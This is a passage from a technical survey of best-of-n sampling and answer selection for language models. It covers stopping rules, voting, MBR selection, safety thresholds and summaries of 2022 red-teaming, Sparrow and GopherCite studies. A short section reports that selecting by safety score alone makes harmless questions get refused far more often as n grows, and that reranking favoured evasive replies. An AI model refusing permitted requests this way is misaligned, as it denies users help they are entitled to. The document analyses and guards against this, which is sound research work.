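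A disadvantage of percentiles is that their distribution is the same for every prompt, so the rule draws the same average number of samples for each. It saves samples by stopping after a lucky draw, but doesn't give more samples to prompts with more to gain. A rule that uses the scores themselves does. For example, if scores follow an exponential distribution with mean *m*, the optimal threshold is *m*·log(*m*/*c*) and the average number of draws is *m*/*c*, so a prompt with twice the spread receives twice as many samples on average. This makes sense only if a point of reward is worth the same on every prompt, which pairwise training doesn't guarantee.

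In practice, the score distribution is unknown at the start, so Kalayci and colleagues' algorithm estimates the ideal threshold from the scores so far and adds a safety margin that shrinks as more arrive. It stops sampling when the best score exceeds this total, so it rarely stops early just because the first few responses were unusually poor. To make scores comparable across prompts, the algorithm converts each one into an acceptance probability, using the Bradley–Terry formula to compare it with the estimated 99th percentile for that prompt.

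The algorithm achieved the same reward as best-of-n with 15–35% fewer responses on average, in tests on AlpacaFarm and HH-RLHF prompts with several combinations of language model and reward model. This saving is plausible given the theoretical limit of one half. The comparison used proxy reward, so it doesn't show that people would find the answers equally good.

Jacobson and colleagues describe two methods from 2026 that estimate the distribution of scores differently. *BEACON*, by Wan and colleagues, starts from a normal distribution with uncertain mean and spread and updates it after each response or, in one version, after each batch. It stops when a measure of the value of continuing falls below a fixed threshold. *LAND*, by Oostermeijer and Jones, first learns a mixture of typical score distributions from other prompts. It stops when the expected improvement from another response falls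 below a threshold, which the developer sets to achieve a chosen average number of responses. This makes the total number of responses easier to predict, provided that new prompts resemble those used for calibration.

Drawing one response at a time saves samples but makes the user wait longer. In the example at the start of this section, a response takes 8 seconds, so 10 draws in a row take 80 seconds, compared with about 12 seconds for best-of-19 in parallel. For about one prompt in eight, the stopping rule needs more than 20 draws, which takes more than 160 seconds.

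### Letting the first batch's speed decide

Jacobson and colleagues limit the wait by allowing at most two batches. Their system measures how long it takes to draw and score the first batch. A slow first batch usually means that the server is busy or the responses are long, so a second batch would probably be slow too. The system can therefore predict the second wait without information about the server's load.

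Percentiles again make the calculation short. If the best response so far is at percentile *u*, a second batch of *k* responses raises the expected best percentile by

$$\frac{k}{k+1}-u+\frac{u^{k+1}}{k+1}$$

The system subtracts a penalty for each response and for each second of waiting, finds the best *k*, and draws the second batch only if the result is positive.

Suppose the best response so far is at percentile 0.9, and the penalty is 0.001 for each new response and 0.005 for each second of waiting. If a second batch would take 5 seconds whatever its size, the best size is 27 responses. The expected gain is 0.066 and the total penalty is 0.052, so the system draws the batch. If the batch would take 10 seconds, the penalty rises to 0.077, which is more than the gain, so the system stops. The gain and the penalty are equal at just under 8 seconds.

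In practice, the system must estimate *u* from the first batch. A simple estimate tends to overrate the best response, which would make the system stop too often. Jacobson and colleagues correct for this with a statistical model trained on scored responses to other prompts.

They tested the method by simulation, using four language models, three reward models and two sets of 100 prompts, with 960 scored responses to each prompt. They drew the waiting times from an assumed distribution with a mean of 5 seconds for a batch of 80. They then added the number of responses to the waiting time, converted into responses at a chosen rate. The table shows how much lower this total is than for best-of-40 at equal reward, averaged over all 24 combinations of models and prompt sets.

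| How a batch's duration depends on its size | Responses that one second of waiting is worth | Saving when the rule ignores the measured time | Saving when the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, since waiting is free | 0 | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Not at all | 10 | −0.3% | 0.5% |
| Not at all | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Partly | 10 | −0.5% | 2.6% |
| Partly | 100 | −0.1% | 2.6% |
| In full proportion | 10 | 10.3% | 14.0% |
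| In full proportion | 100 | 9.9% | 28.2% |

Jacobson and colleagues expect a typical server to fall between the two extremes, and in that case the method saved only 2.6%. The savings are large when duration is proportional to batch size, as on a server so full that it has to generate the responses one after another.

Much of the shortfall comes from having to estimate the score distribution. If waiting time didn't count and the distribution were known exactly, the two-batch rule would save 25% rather than 10.1%. Drawing one response at a time could save almost 49%, but it is slow, which is why the rule uses two batches.

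The assumptions behind the table also favour the method. Waiting times have a standard deviation of twice the mean, and the first batch's speed perfectly predicts the second's. The method's advantage over a rule that ignores speed was smaller when the prediction was less reliable or waiting times varied less. In the simulation, waiting times are unrelated to scores, whereas on a real server long responses take more time and may score differently.

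Nobody has yet reported running the method on a live server. Jacobson and colleagues disclose that AI tools wrote most of the simulation code and that they did not review all of it line by line, so the exact percentages need replication. They also point out that the quality of an answer would depend partly on how busy the server was when the question arrived, which matters if the operator has promised everyone the same service.

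### Testing a cheaper method

Any more efficient method should be compared with best-of-n at the smallest n whose gold reward is close to the peak. If best-of-32 is as good as best-of-64, a method that draws 30% fewer samples than best-of-64 is no improvement, because it still draws more than 32.

A developer can test most stopping rules on the scored responses already collected to choose n. The developer shuffles each prompt's responses, reveals them one at a time or in batches, applies the rule, and records the number of draws and the gold reward of the returned response. Repeating this with many random orders gives a stable average without generating more responses. To test early rejection, the developer also needs the reward model's scores for the same responses cut off at, say, 50, 100 and 200 tokens. These scores show how often early rejection would have kept the responses that score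 highest when complete, and reading the ones it would have rejected shows what kind of answer the method loses.

The developer should measure waiting time on the real server, under both light and heavy load. The average may not show the worst cases, so the developer should also record the wait that the slowest 5% of requests exceed. Capping the number of rounds limits that wait. If sampling reaches the cap before the rule stops it, the system can return the best candidate so far.

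## Choosing among samples without an external reward model

A developer without a suitable reward model can still gain from drawing several samples, because the reference model provides some evidence about which is best. The developer can check which answers agree with one another, use token probabilities to estimate the model's confidence in each answer, or prompt the model to judge its own work. This evidence reflects the model's tendencies, which may not match what people want. If most of the samples share a bad habit, such as flattering the user, selecting by agreement will keep it.

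### Majority voting

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced majority voting for language models in 2022, under the name *self-consistency*. The model reasons through a problem n times, a program extracts the final answer from each response, and the system returns the most common answer. Counting the votes takes almost no computation. The method suits questions whose answers a program can recognise as equal, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

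Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability 0.6. Five votes give the right answer when at least three samples are right, which has probability

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2+5(0.6)^4(0.4)+(0.6)^5 = 68\%$$

With 25 votes the figure is 85%. If each sample is right with probability 0.4, five votes give the right answer 32% of the time, and 25 votes give it 15% of the time.

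When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win the vote without an absolute majority. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time, the right answer will win with enough samples. But if a single wrong answer has a probability of 35%, that answer will win instead. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves the general rule that, as n grows, the vote converges to whichever answer the model gives most often, right or wrong. When that answer is wrong, coverage can approach 100% while the accuracy of voting approaches zero.

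Majority voting doesn't correct errors that the samples share. The samples are drawn independently, but they come from the same model, so if a misconception leads most of them to the same wrong answer, a larger n only makes that answer look more certain. As n grows, accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is right. Accuracy can also rise and then fall. If every question has two possible answers, and the model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 40% chance on the other half, accuracy is 65% with one sample, 66% with three and 58% with 25, and it approaches 50% as n increases further.

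Voting also fails when equivalent answers look different. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) applied voting to AI agents that operate websites, sampling several possible next actions at each step and taking the most common. On WebArena-Lite, ten samples per step raised the success rate from 38.8% to 43.2%, and twenty did not raise it further. On a second benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, success fell from 22.6% with one sample to 15.1% with twenty, probably because votes split between actions that differed in wording but meant the same thing.

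*Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) describes a method by Launer and colleagues that works well for computer programs. It runs every candidate program on the same inputs, groups the programs by how they behave, and picks one from the largest group. The method needs example inputs but not the correct outputs.

### Agreement between free-text responses

Two essays almost never match word for word, so free text needs a looser notion of agreement. *Universal self-consistency*, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023, puts all n responses into one prompt and asks the language model to pick the one most consistent with the others. This takes only one extra call, but the prompt must include every response, so thirty responses of 1,000 tokens need a prompt of more than 30,000 tokens.

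The results depend on the model and on n. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) used the method to choose among 30 responses to the varied requests in AlpacaEval. The length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 34.2% with greedy decoding to 37.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 42.1% to 43.7% for the 70-billion-parameter version. In *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025), the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 87.3% at n = 8 to 85.7% at n = 64. On programming tasks, the method did worse than greedy decoding with that model but better with a 32-billion-parameter one.

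*Minimum Bayes risk* (MBR) selection compares the responses two at a time and returns the one most similar on average to the rest:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y_i}\ \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s(y_i,y_j)$$

where *s* measures similarity. Regularized best-of-n adds such an average to a reward model's score, while MBR selection uses it alone. In this invented example, three candidates explain why bread goes stale.

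| Candidate | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "The starch hardens, and mould may follow." | – | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| B. "The starch hardens." | 0.8 | – | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| C. "Mould grows in the bread." | 0.3 | 0.1 | – | 0.20 |

The rule returns A, which has something in common with both of the others. Now suppose two more samples also blame mould. Each has a similarity of 0.9 to C and to the other new sample, and the same similarities to A and B as C has. The average for C rises to 0.55 while the average for A drops to 0.43, so the rule returns a wrong answer. If *s* is 1 for two responses with the same final answer and 0 otherwise, the rule is majority voting, as *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) notes.

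The choice of *s* affects both the amount of computation and the quality of the selected response. With 30 candidates, a word-overlap measure such as ROUGE needs 435 quick comparisons and no language model. Wu and colleagues found that selecting by ROUGE raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 1.3 percentage points over greedy decoding, averaged over five Llama models. Much of this gain may come from sampling rather than selection. On the two models for which they also tried other sampling settings, single responses drawn with top-p at 0.5 gained 1.5 points, compared with 1.85 for ROUGE selection among 30 candidates.

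Their best measure used Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained as a judge, to rate each candidate from 1 to 5 with another candidate as the reference answer. This raised the win rate by 3.6 points, with larger gains on writing than on mathematics or logic. But the method relies on an external scorer. It also takes 870 judge calls for 30 candidates, because each pair is rated twice, as the rating of A against B can differ from that of B against A. Performance levelled off at about 20 candidates, which need 380 calls.

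### The model's own probabilities

The reference model computes token probabilities as it generates a response, so a measure based on them adds almost no computation. The oldest such measure is the likelihood of the response, which the Meena chatbot used to rank its samples. Each extra token lowers the likelihood, so developers usually average the log-probability over the tokens. Kang and colleagues found that this average favoured longer responses and ones that never reached an answer, often because they kept repeating themselves. When the average was used to select answers to mathematics problems, accuracy stopped improving beyond n = 16.

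They propose *self-certainty*, which uses the whole distribution at each step instead of the probability of the chosen token alone:

$$-\frac{1}{LV}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p_t(j)\big)$$

where L is the length of the response, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and *p*_t(*j*) is the probability of token *j* at step *t*. This is the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's prediction. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.43, while 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give 0.12. Every token in the vocabulary has equal weight, so with a real vocabulary the measure mostly reflects how firmly the model rules out the unlikely tokens. It requires the full distribution, which open-weight models provide but commercial services usually don't.

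Self-certainty can also be used to weight votes. Kang and colleagues rank the n responses from most to least certain and give the response at rank *r* a vote of (n − *r* + 1)^*p*. This is a version of the Borda count, a voting system based on rankings. At *p* = 0 it is a plain majority vote, and at very large *p* the most certain response determines the result. Suppose six responses, from most to least certain, give the answers C, A, A, B, B and B. A majority vote would select B, and taking the most certain response would select C. With *p* = 1, A wins with a total of 9, against 6 each for B and C.

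The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH).

| Method | GSM8K, n = 8 | GSM8K, n = 64 | MATH, n = 8 | MATH, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First usable answer, no selection | 82.1% | 82.1% | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| Universal self-consistency | 87.3% | 85.7% | 54.7% | – |
| Highest self-certainty | 87.3% | 88.9% | 54.6% | 56.7% |
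| Majority vote | 89.4% | 91.0% | 58.6% | 63.4% |
| Votes weighted by rank, *p* = 1.2 | 89.5% | 91.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |

Plain voting provides nearly all of the improvement, and the best *p* varied with n, so a developer would have to tune it for a gain of under one point. Averaging self-certainty over the responses that share an answer did much worse, at 32.9% on MATH with n = 64. Under averaging, an answer that appears only once can beat one that appears 40 times if its response has very high self-certainty. Self-certainty is more useful on tasks where voting can't count exact matches between answers. Selecting responses by self-certainty beat greedy decoding on programming tasks with both models that Kang and colleagues tried.

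*Confidence-filtered voting* discards the least confident responses before the vote. Fu, Wang and colleagues argue in *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) that an average over a long chain of reasoning can hide a single bad stretch, so they measure confidence locally. For each token, they take the average negative log-probability of the *k* most probable tokens, which is high when one token has nearly all the probability. One version averages this over the last 2,048 tokens, and another over the least confident stretches of the response. The system keeps the most confident 10% or 90% of responses and weights each vote by its confidence.

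The table gives results for a method that draws 512 samples, measures confidence over the last 2,048 tokens of each, and keeps the 10% with the highest confidence. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions with 30 problems each.

| Model | Competition | Single response | Majority vote | Filtered vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.2% |
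| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Filtering helped DeepSeek-8B a lot and made no difference to Qwen3-32B. It raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy in one competition and lowered it in the other. Fu and colleagues attribute the drop to overconfidence on problems the model gets wrong. One problem is worth 3.3 points, and their 64 repetitions reshuffle samples for the same 30 problems, so they provide little evidence about new problems. Weighting votes by average confidence without filtering scored within 0.4 points of the plain vote on every dataset.

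*Adapter Thickets* (2026) found smaller effects in a more cautious test, which filtered samples by average log-probability and used separate problems to choose what share to keep. With 160 votes, filtering added about half a percentage point for three groups of models. It added nothing for the fourth, a fully trained reinforcement learning model whose errors were the most alike. That model's samples rarely disagreed, so the filter had little to remove.

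Confidence has a stronger case as a way to save computation. In Fu and colleagues' faster version, the system completes 16 responses to set a threshold, then stops any later response whose confidence over a 2,048-token window drops below it. It stops sampling once one answer holds 95% of the weighted vote. With the stricter threshold, this used 44–85% fewer tokens than a majority vote over 512 responses, and the change in accuracy ranged from −0.9 to +7.8 points. The comparison favours the method because a majority vote could also stop early once its result was clear.

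### The model's own judgment

A developer can also prompt the reference model to assess its own candidates. In a method Ren and colleagues proposed in 2023, the developer asks the model whether a response is correct and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. This takes one short call per candidate and works for any task, but the model has the same gaps in knowledge when it scores a response as when it wrote it.

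*GenSelect* (2025) instead puts the candidates in one prompt and has a reasoning model compare them. Context limits make this hard beyond about 16 candidates, so larger pools need knockout rounds. With groups of 16, 64 candidates need five calls in two rounds, while a knockout between pairs needs 63 comparisons in six rounds. Each call involves long reasoning, so using fewer rounds is much faster. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train small reasoning models for this task.

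If the best of 16 candidates has an 80% chance of winning each pairwise comparison, it wins a four-round knockout tournament only 41% of the time. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) decides each comparison by a vote among judges that examine different aspects of the answers. With three judges who are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, the best candidate would win a comparison 90% of the time and the tournament 64% of the time. If the judges always make the same mistakes, its chance of winning the tournament stays at 41%. The paper warns that language models acting as judges share errors.

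Repeating the assessment has the same limit. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) had models choose among 128 of their own answers using repeated scoring, tournaments and a simpler method that the paper proposes. More rounds of checking made the models' judgments less variable but didn't close the gap between the chosen answer and the best one available. The bias left in the judgments persisted in a test of Gemini 3.1 Pro on command-line tasks.

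In two of Wu and colleagues' tests on open-ended requests, a model judged its own responses. The tests used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4o scores out of 10. Llama-3-8B scored 7.54 with greedy decoding, 7.60 when it rated each of its 30 responses separately, and 7.80 when it rated each using the others as references. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 8.29, 8.35 and 8.52 in the same three conditions. Self-judgment seems to work better when the model compares each response with the others, although 80 conversations are too few to be sure of gains this small.

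### Combining candidates into a new answer

Every method so far returns one of the n samples or the answer that most of them share. *Fusion* instead gives the model all the candidates and asks for a new response that uses the best of each. If three solutions each contain a different error, selection can't return a correct one, but fusion could assemble one from their correct parts. It requires generating one more response from a long prompt.

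Models asked to fuse several candidates into a new response often just copy one of them, according to a finding by Qi and colleagues. *Learning Generative Selection* cites this as a reason to train models to select instead. Training for selection requires less checking, because developers can check the n candidates once in advance, whereas they must check each fused answer after it is generated. The paper accepts that fusion can be effective, and argues only that selection can do equally well. Fusion also removes a safeguard of best-of-n, which can make a response at most n times as likely as in a single draw from the reference model. A fused response may be one that the reference model would almost never have written from the original prompt.

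Structured answers can be combined by calculation. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) does this by extending MBR selection to answers that no sample contains. Suppose three samples label a news story as {politics, economy}, {economy, health} and {politics, health}. If each missing or extra label counts as one error, the answer with the smallest average error has all three labels, because each appears in two of the three samples. The paper reports that such combined answers did better than ordinary MBR selection. The method works only where the developer can define a structure and a distance between answers, so it doesn't help with essays.

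### Votes weighted by reward

A developer with an unreliable reward model can combine it with voting. In *reward-weighted voting*, each response adds a weight to its final answer *a*, and the answer with the largest total wins:

$$V(a)=\sum_{i:\,a_i=a} w_i,\qquad w_i\propto e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}$$

Normalizing these weights gives the selection probabilities of soft best-of-n with λ = 1/β, so the rule returns the answer soft best-of-n would give most often. The rule becomes best-of-n when β is very small and majority voting when β is very large. Suppose one response with a wrong answer scores 3.0 and three with the right answer score 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6. The wrong answer wins with 60% of the weight at β = 1, but the right answer wins with 59% at β = 2.

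*Sample, Don't Search* compared the three rules on 1,024 samples from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, scored with a general-purpose reward model. IFEval, which tests whether a response follows detailed instructions, has no final answers to count, so there the paper replaced the plain vote with ROUGE-based MBR selection and the weighted vote with a reward-weighted version of MBR selection.

| Benchmark | Best-of-n | Majority vote | Reward-weighted vote |
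|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 74.3% | 86.3% | 85.2% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 31.6% | 49.4% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 57.1% | 59.4% | 62.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 45.3% | 43.7% | 46.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 59.3% | 72.6% | 49.5% |

In mathematics, voting beat best-of-n by 12 and 18 points. Part of that gap comes from overoptimization at n = 1,024, and best-of-n would have done better with fewer samples. The reward model also wasn't specialized in mathematics. With a reward model trained for grade-school problems in the same paper, best-of-n kept improving after majority voting had levelled off, and only later declined. On a variant of the problems with altered numbers and irrelevant details, majority voting lost less accuracy than the two rules that rely on the reward model.

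Weighting by reward beat the plain vote on three benchmarks but did far worse on IFEval. This may be partly because the paper tuned β on grade-school mathematics and used that value everywhere, although the right β depends on the spread of the scores.

The paper's own method, QAlign, had the highest accuracy on all five benchmarks, averaging 67.1% against 62.3% for majority voting. It cuts the current response at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts the new response with a probability that depends on the change in reward. After many steps, the responses follow the target distribution of KL-penalised training, and the system takes a majority vote among them. Each step starts from the previous response, so the 1,024 steps of a single chain can't run in parallel.

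Other methods also combine reward with agreement among samples. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a method that discards rare answers and then picks the remaining answer with the highest reward, which protects against a rare answer that the reward model badly overrates. *RoBoN* (2025) draws candidates from several language models and uses a score that combines reward and agreement to select which model's response to add next.

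### Open-ended tasks

For free text, choosing samples by agreement works less well than using a good reward model. The table shows the average gains over greedy decoding that Wu and colleagues reported for five Llama models, with 30 candidates.

| Selection rule | AlpacaEval, percentage points | MT-Bench, points out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MBR, word overlap (ROUGE) | +1.3 | +0.11 |
| MBR, text embeddings | −1.4 | +0.03 |
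| Prometheus scores each response alone | +1.7 | +0.13 |
| MBR, Prometheus as the measure | +3.6 | +0.28 |
| Best-of-n with the Starling reward model | not tested | +0.34 |

The reward model, Starling, did best on MT-Bench, using 30 scores instead of 870 comparisons. Its lead over MBR with Prometheus was small and held for three of the five models. All six judges that Wu and colleagues tried did better when comparing candidates with one another than when scoring each alone. It is therefore worth trying a judge with other candidates as references when no scalar reward model is available. These results are from 2024 and involve models that are now old, so they are better evidence of how the methods rank than of how large the gains are.

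### Which method to try first

Majority voting is the natural starting point for questions with short final answers because it needs no tuning and, in Kang and colleagues' tests, performed nearly as well as the weighted versions. The equivalent for programs is to group candidates by their behaviour on test inputs. Filtering by confidence is worth adding only if it improves results on the developer's own problems, and keeping 90% of the responses is safer than keeping 10%.

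For free text, a developer with enough compute for the extra model calls should try MBR selection on 10 to 20 candidates, using a language model to measure similarity. If no other judge is available, the reference model can judge its own samples. Self-certainty is an alternative that takes less compute, but it requires access to the full token probabilities. Developers should deploy selection by word overlap only if it beats a single response drawn at a better sampling setting.

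About a hundred prompts with known answers are enough to show whether voting could work. The developer draws a large pool of samples for each prompt and checks whether the most common answer is right. The fraction of prompts where it is right estimates the accuracy that voting approaches as n grows, though a smaller n can do better. If the right answer often appears in the pool but is seldom the most common, more votes won't help, and it would be better to collect labels for training a verifier or reward model. The subset estimator for best-of-n doesn't work for voting or MBR selection, because how a candidate ranks depends on which others are in the subset. Drawing many random subsets of size n from the pool and applying the rule to each gives the same kind of curve.

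## Selecting for harmlessness and deciding when to return nothing

Best-of-n always returns one of its candidates, even if all of them are bad. The best of 16 weak essays may still be useful, but if all 16 candidates are harmful, the user gets a harmful answer. A system that aims to avoid bad outputs therefore needs a *threshold*, the lowest score at which it may return an answer, and a *fallback* for when no candidate reaches it. The fallback may be a refusal, "I don't know" or a transfer to a person.

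### Highest safety score or most helpful safe answer

Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a cold remedy. One model scores how helpful each candidate response is, and another estimates the probability that the response is safe. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Helpfulness | Probability of being safe |
|---|---|---|
| A. "I can't discuss medicines." | 0.3 | 0.99 |
| B. "Check the label, because some cold remedies already contain ibuprofen. A pharmacist can confirm." | 2.1 | 0.95 |
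| C. "Yes, take as much of both as you like." | 2.4 | 0.20 |

Selecting by helpfulness alone returns C, and selecting by safety alone returns A, although B is also safe and far more useful. Taking the most helpful candidate with a safety score of at least 0.90 returns B. If every candidate scored below 0.90 on safety, as C does, a system with this threshold would decline, while plain best-of-n with either score would still return one of them.

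Selecting by safety alone also makes refusals more common as n grows. If 5% of responses to a harmless question are refusals, and the scorer always rates a refusal as safest, best-of-16 refuses 56% of the time and best-of-64 96%. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes that, beyond some harmlessness score, further increases may no longer matter to people. It suggests estimating that score from GPT-4's preferences and refining it with human feedback.

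### What a threshold achieves

Suppose 2% of candidates violate a rule. A filter misses 10% of the violations and wrongly rejects 5% of the good responses. Of all candidates, 0.2% are violations that pass and 93.1% are good responses that pass, so the share of violations among passing responses is

$$\frac{0.02\times0.10}{0.02\times0.10+0.98\times0.95}=0.21\%$$

The filter rejects 6.7% of candidates, and nearly three-quarters of those don't violate the rule. The user gets the fallback on 6.7% of requests with one sample and on about one in 50,000 with four. For any n, 0.21% of returned answers violate the rule, as long as the choice among passing candidates is unrelated to whether they violate it.

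If violations tend to score higher on helpfulness, drawing more samples makes the result worse. In the extreme case where a violation that passes the filter always gets the highest helpfulness score, best-of-16 returns a violation about 3% of the time, which is more often than a single draw with no filter.

The 0.21% figure also assumes that violations are spread evenly across prompts. Suppose instead that the model always violates the rule on 2% of prompts and never on the rest. On that 2%, the system should return the fallback, but each extra candidate gives the filter another chance to pass a violation by mistake.

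| n | Chance that a violation passes on a bad prompt | Violations as a share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.7% |
| 16 | 81% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 2.0% |

At n = 64, the filter provides almost no protection. A system that keeps sampling until a response passes has the same problem, so it needs a limit on the number of attempts.

Drawing more samples makes a stricter threshold practical. Suppose a stricter setting misses 1% of violations but rejects 40% of good responses. If violations are spread evenly, the violation rate among passing responses falls to 0.03%. With one sample, the user would get the fallback 41% of the time, but with four samples this falls to 3%.

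### Giving the score a meaningful zero

A threshold needs a score whose absolute value is meaningful, which ordinary pairwise training doesn't provide. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) addresses this by letting annotators reject all the responses they compare. The trained reward is then the log-odds that an annotator would choose the response rather than reject everything, so a score above zero means the response is probably acceptable for that prompt.

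They raise the threshold as n grows to offset the extra chances of error. If F(*t*) is the share of responses to hard prompts that score *t* or less, the threshold τ_n satisfies

$$F(\tau_n)^n = F(0)$$

The chance that at least one of n responses to a hard prompt passes then equals the chance that a single response scores above zero. In the filter example, to keep the chance of an error on a bad prompt at 10% with 16 candidates, the filter would have to miss only 0.66% of violations.

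Rho and Lee tested this with a 270-million-parameter language model that continued film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the gold measure. As n rose from 1 to 32, the average gold reward improved, but the number of unacceptable responses that the reward model accepted rose from 104 to 210. Sampling in two batches of 16, with rising thresholds and the option to return nothing, cut this number to 63, while the average gold reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. The exact counts need checking, because the reported precision of 88% for best-of-32 implies about 1,750 accepted responses, but the test had 1,000 prompts. Judging sentiment is also much simpler than judging harm.

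The right threshold depends on how much worse a bad answer is than no answer. *TIAR* (2026) analyses a common scheme that gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. An answer with probability *p* of being right scores 2*p* − 1 points on average, so declining is better when *p* is below 0.5. If a wrong answer loses 9 points instead of 1, the threshold rises to 0.9.

Applying the threshold in code is safer than describing it in the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the prompt set a threshold of only 10%. The paper also cites work in which models trained for one particular penalty did better than an external threshold when the penalty was high, so a developer whose penalty is fixed may benefit from training a model for it.

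### Harmlessness reranking under red teaming, 2022

In *red teaming*, people deliberately try to elicit harmful output so that developers can find a system's weaknesses. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attempts by 324 crowdworkers at the AI company Anthropic. They compared four kinds of assistant, each with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters:

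- a plain language model
- the same model, prompted with examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour
- the prompted model with reranking
- a model trained with reinforcement learning.

Every assistant showed the tester two replies at each turn, and the tester picked the more harmful one. The reranking system drew 16 replies, scored them with a preference model and showed the two that the model rated least harmful. At the end of the conversation, the tester rated their own success from 0 to 4.

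By these ratings, the reranking system was the hardest to provoke into harmful replies at every size. The preference model's scores showed no difference between reranking and reinforcement learning at 52 billion parameters, but they are weaker evidence because the same model had selected the replies in one system and trained the other. The testers' ratings are also noisy. When other people reviewed a sample of conversations with two of the other assistants, their agreement about whether the provocations had succeeded was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement.

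Ganguli and colleagues thought reranking may have done well because it favoured evasive replies, even though they trained the preference model on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The system still produced some harmful replies. They tested only n = 16, so the experiment doesn't show how protection or evasiveness changes with n.

### Sparrow's separate rules

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, built Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web. They wrote 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. For each reply, Sparrow generated four candidates without searching and four that used search results. It selected the one with the highest value of

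$$\sigma(r-\bar r)\left(\prod_{k=1}^{K}q_k\right)^{1/K}$$

where *r* is the candidate's preference score, *r̄* is the average preference score on a validation set, K is the number of rules and *q*_k is the estimated probability that the candidate follows rule *k*.

This formula has no threshold, and averaging over many rules weakens the effect of each one. Suppose a candidate has a 90% chance of breaking one of 23 rules and certainly follows the rest. Its rule factor is 0.1^(1/23), or about 0.90. It still outscores a fully compliant candidate with an average preference score if people would prefer it slightly more than 55% of the time. Requiring every *q*_k to exceed a minimum would prevent this.

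Sparrow did best on both human preference and resistance to rule-breaking when it combined reranking with reinforcement learning. Testers who tried to make this version break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. People preferred reranked replies for every generator tried, but the 8% reflects training as well as reranking. The system brought no improvement on the rules about stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. Glaese and colleagues suggest this was partly because they had collected less data on those rules, and partly because search results made some bad answers look well supported.

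Judging each rule separately helped the scorer distinguish violations. A classifier that did this ranked a violating conversation above a compliant one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a general harm classifier trained on the same conversations.

### GopherCite's "I don't know"

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) used a score threshold to decide when to answer factual questions. Their system, GopherCite, wrote answers with exact quotations from web pages, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model selected among up to 64 candidates. If the best score fell below the threshold, which was the same for all questions, the system returned "I don't know". Besides training the reward model on comparisons, they also trained it to predict whether people would judge an answer plausible and supported by its quotation. This second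 objective may have helped make its scores comparable across questions.

On 115 short factual questions, choosing among 64 candidates raised the share of plausible and supported answers from 50% to 80% for the model trained only on good examples. On 121 questions that called for explanations, the best system, which used 16 candidates and reinforcement learning, reached 67%. Declining to answer about 30% of questions raised these figures to about 90% and 80%, respectively, among the questions attempted.

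The table shows what these rounded percentages imply for every 100 questions.

| Questions | Good answers kept | Bad answers kept | Good answers withheld | Bad answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 63 | 7 | 17 | 13 |
| Questions that need explanations | 56 | 14 | 11 | 19 |

On the short questions, the threshold withheld more good answers than bad ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad answer would do. Still, the reward model was a better guide to when to decline than the language model's own likelihood.

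A supported answer can still be false. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, people rated 59% of GopherCite's answers as plausible and supported, but only 22% as truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Raising the threshold on the same score wouldn't fix this, because the score measures support rather than truth.

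### Newer results on selection for harmlessness

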